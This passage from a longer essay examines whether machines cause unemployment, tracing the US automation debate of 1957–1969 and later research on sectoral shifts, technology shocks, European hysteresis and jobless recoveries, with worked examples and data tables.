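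In a 2019 post for Econlib, Caplan suggested that people test the machine explanation by drawing a graph of how they think technology has advanced since 1948 before looking at a graph of American unemployment. If technology were an important cause of unemployment, he argued, the two lines should look similar. Most people would presumably draw a line that keeps rising, but unemployment has gone up and down.

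The test works well against the claim that better technology always means fewer jobs, but less well against the claim that technology sometimes causes unemployment, as several readers pointed out. One objected that the graph cannot show what unemployment would have been without the new technology. Another argued that how fast people's skills go out of date matters more than the level of technology.

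A third reader thought Caplan should have looked at people who had left the labour force. The share of American men of prime working age who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 97% in 1960 to 88% in 2014, falling most among the less educated. Another reader replied that women had joined the labour force over much of the same period, which is hard to explain if machines were leaving too little work.

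In a passage quoted in *How to Think About Technological Unemployment*, Sumner, too, concedes that automation may have played a small role in such trends by lowering the wages of unskilled workers and making the remaining jobs less attractive. He also warns against attributing everything to a lack of aggregate demand.

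## The American automation debate of 1957–1969

Unemployment on the scale of the 1930s did not return to the United States after World War II, but in the late 1950s unemployment began to stay higher after recoveries. It averaged 4.2% over the 1948–53 business cycle, 4.4% over the 1953–57 cycle and 5.9% over the 1957–60 cycle. Many people blamed automation, because factories were adopting automatic controls and large firms were buying their first computers at about the same time.

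The rise looks more gradual if one compares only the best year of each cycle. The rate was 2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 5.6% in 1960, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in response to these fears. A gradual rise would fit a slow cause such as technology better than a sudden jump would. But the Korean War had lowered the 1953 rate by bringing military orders and taking many young men out of the civilian labour force. The Vietnam War later had the same effect.

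### The case for blaming automation

People who blamed high unemployment on changes in the structure of the economy became known as structuralists. One was William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. In 1961, according to TIME's *The Economy*, Martin called for programmes such as retraining, and warned that trying to cure structural unemployment with "massive monetary and fiscal stimulation" would cause inflation. President John F. Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, answered that the real cause was "inadequate demand".

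The structuralists could point to many displaced workers. Output per hour on farms rose by 5.7% a year after the war while farm output grew by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left had little schooling and no skills that city employers wanted, and Black workers also faced discrimination. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Yet national unemployment was fairly low in these years, so the coalfields could suffer severe job losses while most people elsewhere who wanted work found it.

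In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum containing the boldest version of the machine explanation. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* attributes the memorandum to W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machinery. The committee thought cybernation would allow almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. A machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced.

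To support this, the Ad Hoc Committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, and unemployment of 5.5% or above so far in the 1960s. It estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the number officially unemployed, because many had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". The committee expected private industry to create almost no new jobs once cybernation spread through services.

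None of these figures separates the effect of machines from that of weak spending. 1961 was the first year of a recovery, when output per hour usually grows quickly because firms that kept more staff than they needed during the recession can raise output without hiring. Private firms also create few jobs when their sales grow slowly.

The memorandum contains a theory of weak spending. Machines take over production, the displaced workers have too little income to buy what they need, firms therefore make less, and other people lose their jobs. The committee blamed the use of jobs as the main way of giving people money to spend. It proposed giving everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right". Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* quotes this proposal in order to attack it. Such an income would raise total spending, much as a tax cut would. Unlike the Keynesians, the committee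 thought that no ordinary increase in demand could provide enough jobs.

A White House lawyer replied two weeks later that the President had asked Congress for a commission on technological change, which became the National Commission.

### The congressional study of 1961

By then, James Knowles and Edward Kalachek had already tested the machine explanation for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, in *Higher Unemployment Rates, 1957–60* (1961). They compared two hypotheses. The first was that total spending had grown too slowly to employ everyone. The second, which they called "structural transformation", was that unemployment had stayed high since mid-1957 "in the face of adequate overall demand forces" and despite a sufficient number of job opportunities (quoted in Killingsworth, *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, 1979).

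If this second hypothesis was right, productivity should have sped up after 1957, but Knowles and Kalachek did not find a speed-up that could account for the extra unemployment. The National Commission's later figures allow a rough check. Output grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4% a year, or 2.8% in total, would have kept unemployment from rising. The labour force grew by 1.5% a year, which leaves about 1.3% for growth in output per worker. Working hours were getting slightly shorter, so output per hour must have grown a little faster, at perhaps 1.6% to 2% a year, compared with a postwar trend of 2.8% for the whole economy.

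Productivity therefore seems to have grown more slowly than usual while unemployment was rising. Weak sales may have caused part of the slowdown, since firms keep some workers they do not need when sales are weak, and this could hide some technical progress. But it is hard to see how machines could have raised unemployment so much without affecting these figures at all.

Productivity growth had sped up since before the war. Output per hour in the private economy grew by 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965, compared with 2% in the previous 35 years. Farming accounted for much of the difference. Outside farming, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%. Productivity was already growing faster in the years to 1953, when output grew by 5.2% a year and unemployment was low.

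Knowles and Kalachek next asked whether joblessness had become more concentrated among workers whom machines could replace. Factory workers always suffer more than office workers in a slump, so high unemployment among them would not have been enough evidence. Instead, they used the relation between each group's unemployment and the national rate in 1948–57 to predict the group's rate in 1960. To take an invented example, suppose the unemployment rate for machine operators had normally been one and a half times the national rate. With national unemployment at 5.6%, the expected rate for operators would be 8.4%. An actual rate of 10% would suggest that something had happened to operators in particular.

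Actual unemployment was below the predicted rate for most of the groups that the study classed as technologically vulnerable. Unemployment had also risen less than earlier experience suggested among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries, each taken as a whole. The Council of Economic Advisers later repeated the analysis for 1962 and often cited the results.

The vacancy figures support the same conclusion. There were about 30% fewer job openings in 1959–60 than in 1955–57, although more people were unemployed. The United States had no full survey of vacancies at the time, so the figure is a rough guide, but a fall this large is hard to reconcile with a shortage of suitable workers. The productivity figures are better evidence against the stronger claim that machines had reduced the need for workers of every kind.

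The study also looked at working hours and labour force participation. An employer with plenty of orders and too few qualified people would ask staff to work longer, and good prospects would draw more people into the labour market. But according to the National Commission, average hours in private non-farm jobs fell from 2,032 a year in 1956 to 1,991 in 1960, slightly faster than their long-run decline. The Ad Hoc Committee took falling participation as a sign that machines had permanently excluded people from work, but people also stop looking for work when jobs are scarce.

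Knowles and Kalachek concluded that weak demand caused the high unemployment, and estimated that enough demand could lower the rate to between 4.0% and 4.2%. The estimate made their conclusion more useful, because the government could test it by trying to raise demand.

The finding about vulnerable groups held for most of them, so machines may have made matters worse in some occupations. Because the study compared later unemployment with that of 1948–57, it could show only whether unemployment had become more structural since then. If technology had been harming unskilled workers at a steady rate since the war, the 1948–57 figures would already include some of that harm.

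### The case for a tax cut

Heller's Council accepted that structural change caused unemployment, but saw no evidence that this kind of unemployment had grown since the war. It blamed high unemployment on what it called fiscal drag. Income tax takes a larger share of income as people earn more, so in a recovery tax revenue tends to grow faster than government spending. If national income rises by 50, tax revenue by 15 and government spending by only 5, the government takes 10 more out of the economy than before, after accounting for its spending. The Council thought this had repeatedly stopped recoveries before the economy reached full employment.

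The Council popularised the idea of a "full-employment gap", the difference between what the economy produced and what it could produce with everyone at work. In its 1962 report, it put the gap at $40 billion, which the Tax Foundation, an American research group, thought was perhaps generous. To close the gap, the Council proposed a tax cut, first of $10 billion and eventually of $13 billion. In his tax message of January 1963, Kennedy promised an increase in output several times as large as the cut (Tax Foundation, 1963).

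That promise depended on how much of the money people would spend. A tax cut has a smaller multiplier than public works of the same cost, because people save part of the cut, while the government spends the full amount on public works. If people spend 60% of extra income, as in the earlier example, a cut of $13 billion adds $7.8 billion to spending at first and $19.5 billion in the end, one and a half times the cut. If they spend 75%, the total is $39 billion, three times the cut and almost enough to close the gap. The Council therefore had a stronger case that a tax cut would raise spending than for any particular estimate of how much.

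Structuralists wanted more retraining and help for workers to move. The Council did not oppose this, but argued that training could do little while there were too few jobs for trained workers. The government was spending about $130 million on its main training programme, a hundredth of the proposed tax cut. If particular skills became scarce, the Council expected employers to train people themselves, as it thought they had always done. It also expected the groups and regions with the highest unemployment to gain most from the tax cut, because an unemployed person "would get a job", in Killingsworth's paraphrase, and a job was worth far more than a refund.

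In October 1963, when unemployment was 5.6%, Heller told a Senate committee that a large tax cut would by itself bring the rate down to 4%, and that structural problems would not prevent this. Congress passed the cut early in 1964, and unemployment then fell as follows.

| Date | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Early 1964, when the tax cut passed | 5.4% |
| End of 1964 | about 5% |
| End of 1965 | 4.1% |
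| Early 1969 | 3.3% |

The unemployment rate fell faster in 1965 than the Council had predicted, and by the end of that year it was within the range Knowles and Kalachek had given in 1961. From 1966, many leading economists treated the matter as settled.

### The National Commission

The National Commission reported in February 1966, when unemployment was about 4%. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, who had worked for Heller's Council, but also Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson Jr., who headed the computer maker IBM. They agreed that the persistently high unemployment after the Korean War was "the consequence of passive public policy", not of accelerated technological progress.

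They reasoned that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of the labour force and productivity, less any reduction in working hours. They expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year for the next five years and productivity by about 2.8%, with hours falling slowly. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising, although the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long.

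The Ad Hoc Committee had similarly calculated that output had to grow by $30 billion a year. Both groups therefore agreed that rising productivity increased the spending needed for full employment, but they disagreed about whether spending could keep up. The commission pointed out that output had grown by slightly more than 4.5% a year since the end of 1960, and that unemployment had fallen.

This sum alone cannot show what caused the unemployment of the late 1950s, because unemployment would also have been lower if productivity had grown more slowly. The National Commission acknowledged this, but thought that deliberately holding back productivity would be disastrous for living standards. It blamed demand partly because demand had grown unusually slowly, which is evidence about what had changed. Its other reason, that the government could do something about demand, only helps in choosing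 a remedy.

The commission also looked for signs of a technological revolution. In a study for the commission, Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in 1885–1919 to 14 years in 1945–64. The commissioners accepted that change had sped up, but saw no sharp break and did not expect one in the next ten years. They reasoned that a technology that would have a large effect within a decade would probably already be at least in commercial development.

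The commission was much more worried about displacement than this verdict might suggest. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of those, or roughly 5 to 7 million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and that the level of demand largely determined how long displaced people stayed unemployed. It recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families, help for people in declining areas to move, and public jobs for those who could not find others. Some of these proposals resembled what the Ad Hoc Committee had wanted for different reasons.

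### Killingsworth's rebuttal

Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, argued the structuralist case before the Senate in 1963. Fifteen years later, in his presidential address to the Industrial Relations Research Association, he argued that his opponents had never refuted it.

Killingsworth's first complaint was that the 1961 study had tested a claim that no structuralist had made. He said none of them had argued that structural unemployment suddenly surged in mid-1957, that demand was adequate between 1957 and 1960, or that there were enough jobs for everyone. Nor had they said that structural unemployment would show up clearly in the official categories of occupation and industry, which he thought were too crude for the purpose. He called this version of the hypothesis a "hoax" and had objected to it repeatedly, but books in the 1970s were still presenting it as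 the structuralist position.

He himself claimed that changes in technology and industry had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farms needed far fewer people, while education, health care and research needed many more, so demand fell for workers with little schooling and rose for well-educated ones. Young people were staying in school longer and most displaced farm workers had found other jobs, but the labour force was still adapting too slowly. As evidence, he pointed out that unemployment had been rising among less-educated workers while falling among better-educated ones.

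Killingsworth granted that fiscal drag was part of the problem, but he doubted that a general rise in spending would create many more jobs for unskilled workers than for skilled ones. He expected employers to run short of skilled workers first and raise pay to compete for them, so that inflation would become a problem before unemployment fell to 4%.

Unemployment did fall below 4%, but Killingsworth argued that other causes accounted for most of the decline. By 1969 the Vietnam War had taken many young men into the armed forces and led others to enrol in college. In 1965 the government began counting people on certain subsidised work and training programmes as employed, and those programmes had grown. The government changed its definitions again in 1967. Killingsworth estimated how much each of these changes had lowered the reported unemployment rate.

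| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| Young men in the armed forces or in college because of the war | −0.9 points |
| People on government programmes counted as employed, and growth of those programmes | −0.5 points |
| Changes in definitions in 1967 | −0.2 points |
| Everything else, including the tax cut | −0.5 points |
| Total fall, from 5.4% to 3.3% | −2.1 points |

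The first three add up to 1.6 points, about three-quarters of the fall. Without them, he concluded, unemployment would not have dropped below about 4.9%. He found it ironic that economists had taken the effects of a military draft and government job programmes as proof that free labour markets worked.

He added that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, and that employment among less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969 despite the boom. He believed that the twist had continued throughout and that the war had hidden it.

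### What the rebuttal leaves standing

Killingsworth was right that the tax cut did not deserve all the credit. Economists had been too quick to treat everything that happened after it as a result of it. Later tax policy also makes the effect of the cut hard to judge. Johnson got a tax surcharge through Congress in 1968, as *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut* describes, yet unemployment kept falling into early 1969.

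But whether machines or weak spending caused the unemployment is a separate question from whether a tax cut cured it. Military orders are also spending, and a factory that hires people to make army trucks is responding to a customer, just as it would if households bought more cars. The new blue-collar jobs in defence are therefore evidence that firms could find uses for manual workers when someone paid for what they made. This counts against the view that automation had made those workers unemployable. It is weaker evidence against Killingsworth's position, because war orders created an unusual amount of factory work, and the same money spent on schools and hospitals might have employed different people.

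His table also puts the effect of these orders in the wrong category for his argument. The 0.9 points he attributes to the war cover only the men it removed from the civilian labour force. The extra spending on weapons and supplies falls under "everything else", along with the tax cut and any other growth in demand. That whole category would have lowered unemployment by only half a point in five years, which seems very little for such a strong boom.

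The timing makes this harder to believe. Unemployment had fallen by 1.3 of the 2.1 points by the end of 1965, before the 1967 definitions existed and before most of the build-up in Vietnam. Even if the government programmes had already had their full effect of 0.5 points, which is unlikely because they were still expanding, 0.8 points of the fall would remain. Yet Killingsworth leaves only 0.5 points for other causes over the whole period to 1969. Either the war had already taken 0.3 points off the rate by the end of 1965, or other forces raised unemployment during the boom that followed. Both are possible, but a simpler explanation is that his figure of 1.6 points is too high.

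The estimate for young men is the most likely source of the excess. Taking people out of the labour force lowers unemployment by a given amount only if there would have been the same number of jobs had they stayed. But with more people available for work, the government and the Federal Reserve could have let spending grow further before worrying about inflation. The return of millions of servicemen after the Second World War, for example, had not brought back mass unemployment. To the extent that drafted men did leave jobs for others to fill, unemployed people must also have been able to do those jobs.

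The changes in definition are a sounder objection, since counting someone as employed does not create a job. They revive the dispute over whether people on work relief in the 1930s were unemployed. Restoring the old definitions would raise the 1969 rate by at most 0.7 points, from 3.3% to 4.0%, and part of that increase would come from counting people as unemployed who really were working, on programmes that had not existed before. A rate of 4.0% would still be well below the 5.4% of early 1964, and below or very close to the level at which Killingsworth had expected shortages of skilled workers to stop unemployment from falling further.

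Inflation did rise in the later 1960s, as he and Martin had warned. People were already expressing concern about inflation when the National Commission finished its report, with unemployment at 4%. The rise suggests that the economy could not sustain unemployment as low as 3.3%, so structural and frictional unemployment may have been nearer to 4% than to 3%. It does not suggest that they were anywhere near the 5.9% average of 1957–60.

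Killingsworth's complaint about the 1961 study also has some force, but in making it he largely conceded the point that the study set out to settle. He said that nobody had claimed a sudden increase in structural unemployment, and that nobody thought demand had been adequate. Knowles and Kalachek were trying to explain why unemployment was higher in 1957–60 than in the two previous cycles. The twist had been under way since the war, yet average unemployment hardly changed between 1948–53 and 1953–57, so the twist does not explain a rise of 1.5 points in the next cycle. His argument is better suited to explaining the slow climb in unemployment from one peak year to the next.

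The twist itself may well have been real. The National Commission found that professional and technical workers had grown from 6.6% of all employment in 1947 to 12.2% in 1964, while manual workers had fallen from 41% to 36%. But schools were also producing better-educated workers, and the commission thought the evidence was too fragmentary to show whether demand was changing faster than supply. It noted that Japan and Western Europe ran advanced industries with much less-educated workforces, so new technology did not require a fixed level of schooling.

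High unemployment among less-educated workers also does not show that a lack of schooling keeps them out of work. An employer with many applicants for each job can insist on a high-school diploma for work that does not need one, but may drop the requirement or change the job when applicants are scarce. Killingsworth himself wrote that employers almost never redesign jobs to suit the available workers, but he qualified the claim with "in peacetime". His finding that less-educated men lost ground even in the boom is better evidence for the twist. By his own account, though, there were fewer workers with little education each year, so their employment could fall without their chances of finding a job worsening.

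As the war wound down, unemployment rose again. It averaged 2.8 million people in 1969 and 5.7 million from 1970 until Killingsworth's address. In July 1978, with unemployment at 5.7%, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that policy had to aim at specific structural problems. Heller had said almost the opposite when the rate was 5.6%. Killingsworth saw the chairman's statement as a belated admission that the structuralists had been right, although he accepted that the unemployment totals alone did not prove them right. The end of a war cuts military orders and brings soldiers home, so unemployment would have tended to rise under either theory.

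## Shifts between industries, productivity jumps and jobless recoveries, 1973–2009

The 1970s made the spending explanation harder to defend. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and US unemployment rose from below 5% to 9% by May 1975. Consumer prices also rose faster than they had since the late 1940s, although weak spending should have held them down. Economists began looking for causes that could raise unemployment without a fall in total spending.

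### Uneven growth across industries

In 1982 the American economist David Lilien suggested that much unemployment came from shifts between industries. Suppose people buy fewer cars and more health care but spend the same in total. Car makers lay off workers at once, but those workers need time to find jobs in hospitals, and unemployment is higher until they do. New technology could cause such a shift, but so could imports, expensive oil or a change in tastes.

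Lilien measured how unevenly employment grew each year across 11 sectors of the American economy. Unemployment was high when growth was uneven, and he concluded that shifts between sectors caused half or more of the postwar swings in unemployment. Many economists accepted this, according to *Cyclical Unemployment* (Abraham and Katz, 1986). If Lilien was right, raising government spending could do little about these swings.

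Abraham and Katz showed that a fall in demand produces the same pattern. In the invented economy below, services and manufacturing start equal in size. Service jobs normally grow by 3% a year and manufacturing jobs by 1%. When GDP growth is one point below its trend, job growth falls by half a point in services and by one and a half points in manufacturing. Lilien's measure is half the gap between the two sectors' job growth rates.

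| Year | GDP growth relative to trend | Growth in service jobs | Growth in manufacturing jobs | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 3% | 1% | 1 point |
| Recession | −2 points | 2% | −2% | 2 points |
| Boom | +1 point | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |

Job growth is most uneven across industries during the recession, but no factory worker has to move into nursing, because the factories hire again when spending recovers. In the real economy, too, sectors with slower long-run job growth tended to be more sensitive to recessions, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 11 sectors for 1949–80. Growth would also be more uneven in recessions if firing people cost firms less than hiring them, because the most sensitive industries would then shrink faster in a slump than they grew in a recovery.

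The vacancy test can distinguish the two theories, because vacancies should rise if workers are moving to growing industries and fall if spending has dropped. The United States still had no continuous national count of vacancies, so Abraham and Katz used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 city newspapers, divided by total employment.

They found that advertising fell when growth became more uneven. In a year when Lilien's measure was one standard deviation higher, unemployment was about 0.7 percentage points higher and advertising about 9% lower, after adjusting for unexpected money growth, a time trend and conditions in the previous year.

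Newspaper advertisements are an imperfect measure of vacancies, but the likely error does not explain the evidence against Lilien's theory. The most common shift in these years was from manufacturing to services, and manufacturers seem to have advertised less of their hiring than other employers. A shift to services should therefore have raised the advertising index. In Minneapolis and St Paul, which did count vacancies, a 1% change in vacancies went with a change of about 0.9% in advertising. British vacancy figures for 1961–81 also fell when growth was more uneven across industries.

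A harder problem for the vacancy test is that a shift between industries can reduce spending. Laid-off car workers buy less, so other firms stop hiring, and vacancies may rise little. Abraham and Katz accept this, but point out that higher spending could cure the unemployment caused by this fall in spending, whatever set it off. The test is therefore a better guide to the remedy for unemployment than to its original cause.

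It also concerns swings in unemployment rather than its average level. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measures shifts between industries by how far their share prices moved apart. By this measure, the shifts account for about 40% of unemployment on average, but cyclical shocks better explain much of its rise and fall. One would expect this if industries are always growing and shrinking, and recessions add to the unemployment this causes.

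### What happens to hours when technology improves

Lilien's measure could not separate new technology from other causes of shifts between industries. In the 1980s, real business cycle theorists explained booms and slumps mostly as the economy's response to faster or slower technical progress. In the standard form of their theory, people work more when technology improves because an hour of work produces more, which is the opposite of what people who fear machines expect.

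To test it, economists had to separate technology from everything else that changes output per hour. Busy firms push their staff harder, for example, so productivity can rise in a boom without new technology. Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, assumed that only technology can change output per hour permanently. He used a statistical model to predict productivity and hours worked from their recent past, then split the changes it did not predict into those that affected productivity permanently and those whose effect on productivity faded. He treated the first kind as technology shocks and traced what happened to hours after them.

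Hours worked fell persistently after technology improved. Galí found the same in most of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. Other kinds of shocks moved productivity and hours in the same direction.

Sticky prices can explain the fall. In the economy with 100 workers and total spending of 10,000, a new machine does not change the number of jobs if firms cut their prices as their costs fall. Suppose instead output per worker rises by 25% but firms don't change their prices for a year. Customers still spend 10,000 and buy the same quantity of goods as before, which 80 workers can now make. The other 20 are out of work until prices fall by a fifth or spending rises to 12,500.

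Both explanations are partly right about those 20 workers, as they were in the hot-dog economy when buyers took only 12 pairs. A central bank that saw the productivity improvement coming could prevent the job losses by letting spending grow faster. The first two of the five tests would still point clearly to machines, since output does not fall and productivity jumps.

In the technology shocks Galí identified, hours fall while output rises, but in actual recessions both fall together. He therefore did not conclude that technology causes recessions. Something other than better technology must cause most of the swings in hours and output.

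### A second method and its critics

Galí's assumption may be wrong, because a change in taxes on capital or a slump that damages workers' skills could also alter productivity permanently. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, therefore measured technology by taking productivity in each industry and removing the part that came from working people and machines harder. Firms do not report effort, but hours per worker give a rough guide to it, because a firm that needs more work from its staff will usually ask for both longer hours and greater effort. They also adjusted for economies of scale and for firms' power to set prices.

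The corrected measure of technology varied about half as much as ordinary productivity. When technology improved, hours worked fell within the year and recovered over the next two. Output hardly changed at first and then rose strongly. Business investment also fell at first, as one would expect if firms needed less equipment to make everything they could sell.

The best evidence for sticky prices comes from a study of Italian firms by Marchetti and Nucci, which Basu and colleagues describe. Marchetti and Nucci applied the same method to individual firms and had data on how often each one changed its prices. Better technology reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms whose prices were sticky. Basu and colleagues consider other explanations possible. For example, workers and firms may need time to learn a new technology, or recessions may lead firms to reorganise, in which case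 the slump would be causing the improvement in technology.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, made the same assumption as Galí but found that hours rise. In their data for 1948–2001, a typical technology shock immediately raised output by 1.17% and hours per person by 0.34%, and both kept rising for a time. The results differed mainly because Galí's side used the growth rate of hours, which allows for permanent changes in how much people work, while Christiano and colleagues used the level of hours per person, which means assuming that hours always return to normal.

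Standard tests could not show whether to use levels or growth rates of hours, so the three economists asked which model could better explain the other's result. If hours really rise, an economist who wrongly uses growth rates will typically find a fall about as large as the one in the data. If hours really fall, wrongly using levels does not typically produce a rise, though the results vary so much that a rise could occur by chance. On this evidence they put the odds at about two to one in favour of levels, and much higher once they included a further statistical test. In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2003), they also found that hours rise when they used an earlier version of Basu and colleagues' own measure of technology.

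Their opponents replied, with good reason, that hours per person had drifted over the decades because the population aged, young people stayed in school longer and government employment changed, all of which had little to do with the business cycle. *Measures of Per Capita Hours and Their Implications for the Technology-Hours Debate* adjusts for these trends. With this adjustment, hours fall after a technology shock whether one uses levels or growth rates.

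On balance, the evidence suggests that better technology briefly reduces hours worked, but the effect may also depend on the central bank. Christiano and colleagues suggest that hours may rise because monetary policy has overcome the effects of sticky prices and wages. Basu and colleagues reason that hours will fall unless monetary policy responds in time, but think central banks usually notice improvements in technology late. Both accounts imply that machines are more likely to raise unemployment when spending doesn't keep up with productivity.

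The two sides agree more closely about recessions. Christiano and colleagues find that permanent changes in technology contribute very little to the business cycle. A review of the research, *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations* (2005), concludes that most of the evidence points to demand as the main force behind it.

### Europe's lasting unemployment

A fall in hours that lasts a year or two cannot explain the long rise in unemployment in Western Europe. British unemployment never rose above 3.3% between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was over 12%. In the European Community as a whole, the rate roughly quadrupled between 1970 and the mid-1980s. Machines are an unlikely cause, because productivity growth in Western Europe roughly halved after 1973.

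Many economists blamed high unemployment in Europe on generous benefits, strong unions and rules that made firing expensive. These can discourage firms from hiring and make unemployed people slower to take a job. The timing is a problem for this explanation. Several countries tightened their rules in the 1970s, but many of the rules already existed in the 1960s, when unemployment was lower in Europe than in the United States.

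Weak demand fits the timing better, at least at first. Around 1980, central banks raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation, and unemployment jumped. But if spending had remained far too low, inflation should have kept falling. By the late 1980s it had stopped falling in much of Europe, although unemployment was still high. This suggested the natural rate of unemployment had risen.

In 1986 Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers offered an explanation that combined demand and structural causes. They borrowed the word "hysteresis" from physics, where it describes an effect that persists after its cause has gone. Their main argument was that unions bargain over wages for people who have jobs, the "insiders", and soon stop considering people who lose their jobs.

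For example, suppose spending in the economy with 100 workers falls unexpectedly from 10,000 to 9,000, and ten people lose their jobs. When spending returns to 10,000, the 90 who still have jobs can ask for about 111 each instead of 100. Their higher pay absorbs all the extra spending, so firms have no money left to hire the other ten, who stay unemployed even though spending has recovered.

Long unemployment can also make people less likely to find work. Their skills go out of date, some search less hard, and employers distrust long gaps in a job history. The long-term unemployed then compete less for the available jobs and do little to hold down wages.

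Later research gave hysteresis some support. In the 1990s the American economist Laurence Ball compared rich countries and found that unemployment was more likely to stay high where central banks had done little to fight the recessions of the early 1980s. In 2000 Blanchard and Justin Wolfers argued that labour-market rules affected unemployment mainly by making the effects of bad shocks last longer. This would explain why rules that had seemed harmless in the 1960s became a problem after 1973.

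Hysteresis makes two of the five tests less reliable the longer a slump lasts. After ten years, employers may struggle to fill vacancies even though there are many unemployed people for each one, and extra spending may produce more inflation than jobs. Both results suggest structural unemployment, even if a fall in spending started the slump and no new machine was involved. The damage may still be reversible, as it was in the United States when war orders ended a decade of high unemployment.

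### Recoveries without jobs

American unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982 but had fallen close to 5% by 1989, whereas Europe's ratcheted upwards. However, American jobs became slower to return after recessions. Employment had usually started growing within about three months of output, but it took longer after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001.

By June 2003, output was 4.5% above its low point in the third quarter of 2001. Yet *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* (Groshen and Potter, 2003) reports that the number of jobs fell by almost 0.4% in 2002 and by another 0.3% in the first seven months of 2003. Average working hours had hardly changed, so output was growing because people produced more per hour. One would expect output and productivity to rise without new jobs if machines were replacing workers.

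Groshen and Potter blamed structural change in general. They first looked at temporary layoffs, in which a firm sends workers home and expects to recall them. These layoffs rose in each of the four recessions before 1990–91 and fell quickly afterwards, but they barely rose in 1990–91 and mattered even less in 2001. A firm can recall workers in days, but creating a new job and finding someone to fill it takes much longer.

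Groshen and Potter sorted 70 industries by whether their job losses or gains during a recession reversed in the following year. They classed changes that continued as structural. Industries with structural changes had 51% of all jobs in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57% in 1990–91 and 79% in 2001.

The second finding is weaker than it looks. An industry that cuts jobs because its sales fall will probably keep cutting them if sales are still weak a year later. The method will class those cuts as structural, even though the industry would rehire the workers if sales recovered. A recovery in which few industries hire will therefore appear structural almost by definition. Groshen and Potter also suggest that better monetary and fiscal policy may have prevented many of the usual cyclical job losses, which would raise the structural share even without any increase in structural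 change.

Their explanation for the decline in temporary layoffs has a similar problem. Employers had begun hiring temporary staff for busy periods, and jobs in the temporary staffing industry rose from 214,000 in 1972 to nearly 4 million in 2000. Fewer workers had union contracts that called for temporary layoffs. Both changes could have reduced temporary layoffs even if firms were cutting jobs for the same reasons as before.

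A new national survey showed that layoffs, hiring and vacancies all declined slightly in 2002. The drop in vacancies also gave no sign that firms were short of suitable workers. Groshen and Potter inferred that employers were creating too few jobs, perhaps because of the approaching war in Iraq, accounting scandals and weak financial markets. These are reasons for firms to put off spending. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) also found that shifts between broad industries did not adequately explain the slow job growth.

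### What recessions do to routine jobs

Measures of shifts between industries can miss changes within them. A bank may replace clerks with software and hire more analysts without employment in banking shrinking. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) therefore looked at occupations in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. Many clerks and machine operators do what economists call routine jobs, which are middle-skill jobs that follow set procedures. These jobs are among the easiest to automate, and their share of American employment had been shrinking for 35 years.

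Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all losses of routine jobs occurred during downturns. They also found that the failure of these jobs to return could account for the jobless recoveries as a whole.

Steady improvements in technology can produce these sudden losses. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks, and better software makes one of them unnecessary each year. While business is good, the insurer keeps them all, because layoffs are unpleasant and reorganising the office would interrupt profitable work. In the eighth year a recession cuts its sales, and it dismisses 15 clerks. When sales return to normal, it rehires only seven, because software has made the other eight unnecessary.

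Fifteen clerks lost their jobs that year because of the recession, and the software explains why eight of those jobs did not return.

If technology was the main reason for jobless recoveries, they should have appeared in other rich countries with access to the same technology. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the more recent recessions, but employment did not. Jobs also did not recover more slowly in industries that relied more on routine work or were more exposed to robots, and middle-skill employment showed no slowdown. A summary by IZA, a labour research institute in Germany, describes jobless recoveries as an American phenomenon.

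This is strong evidence against technology as a sufficient cause, but it does not contradict Jaimovich and Siu's figures for the United States. American firms can dismiss people more easily than firms in most of the other countries, so they may be more likely to delay reorganising until a recession. Graetz and Michaels also studied whether recoveries had changed, not whether automation reduced routine work over the whole period. Routine work declined in Europe too.

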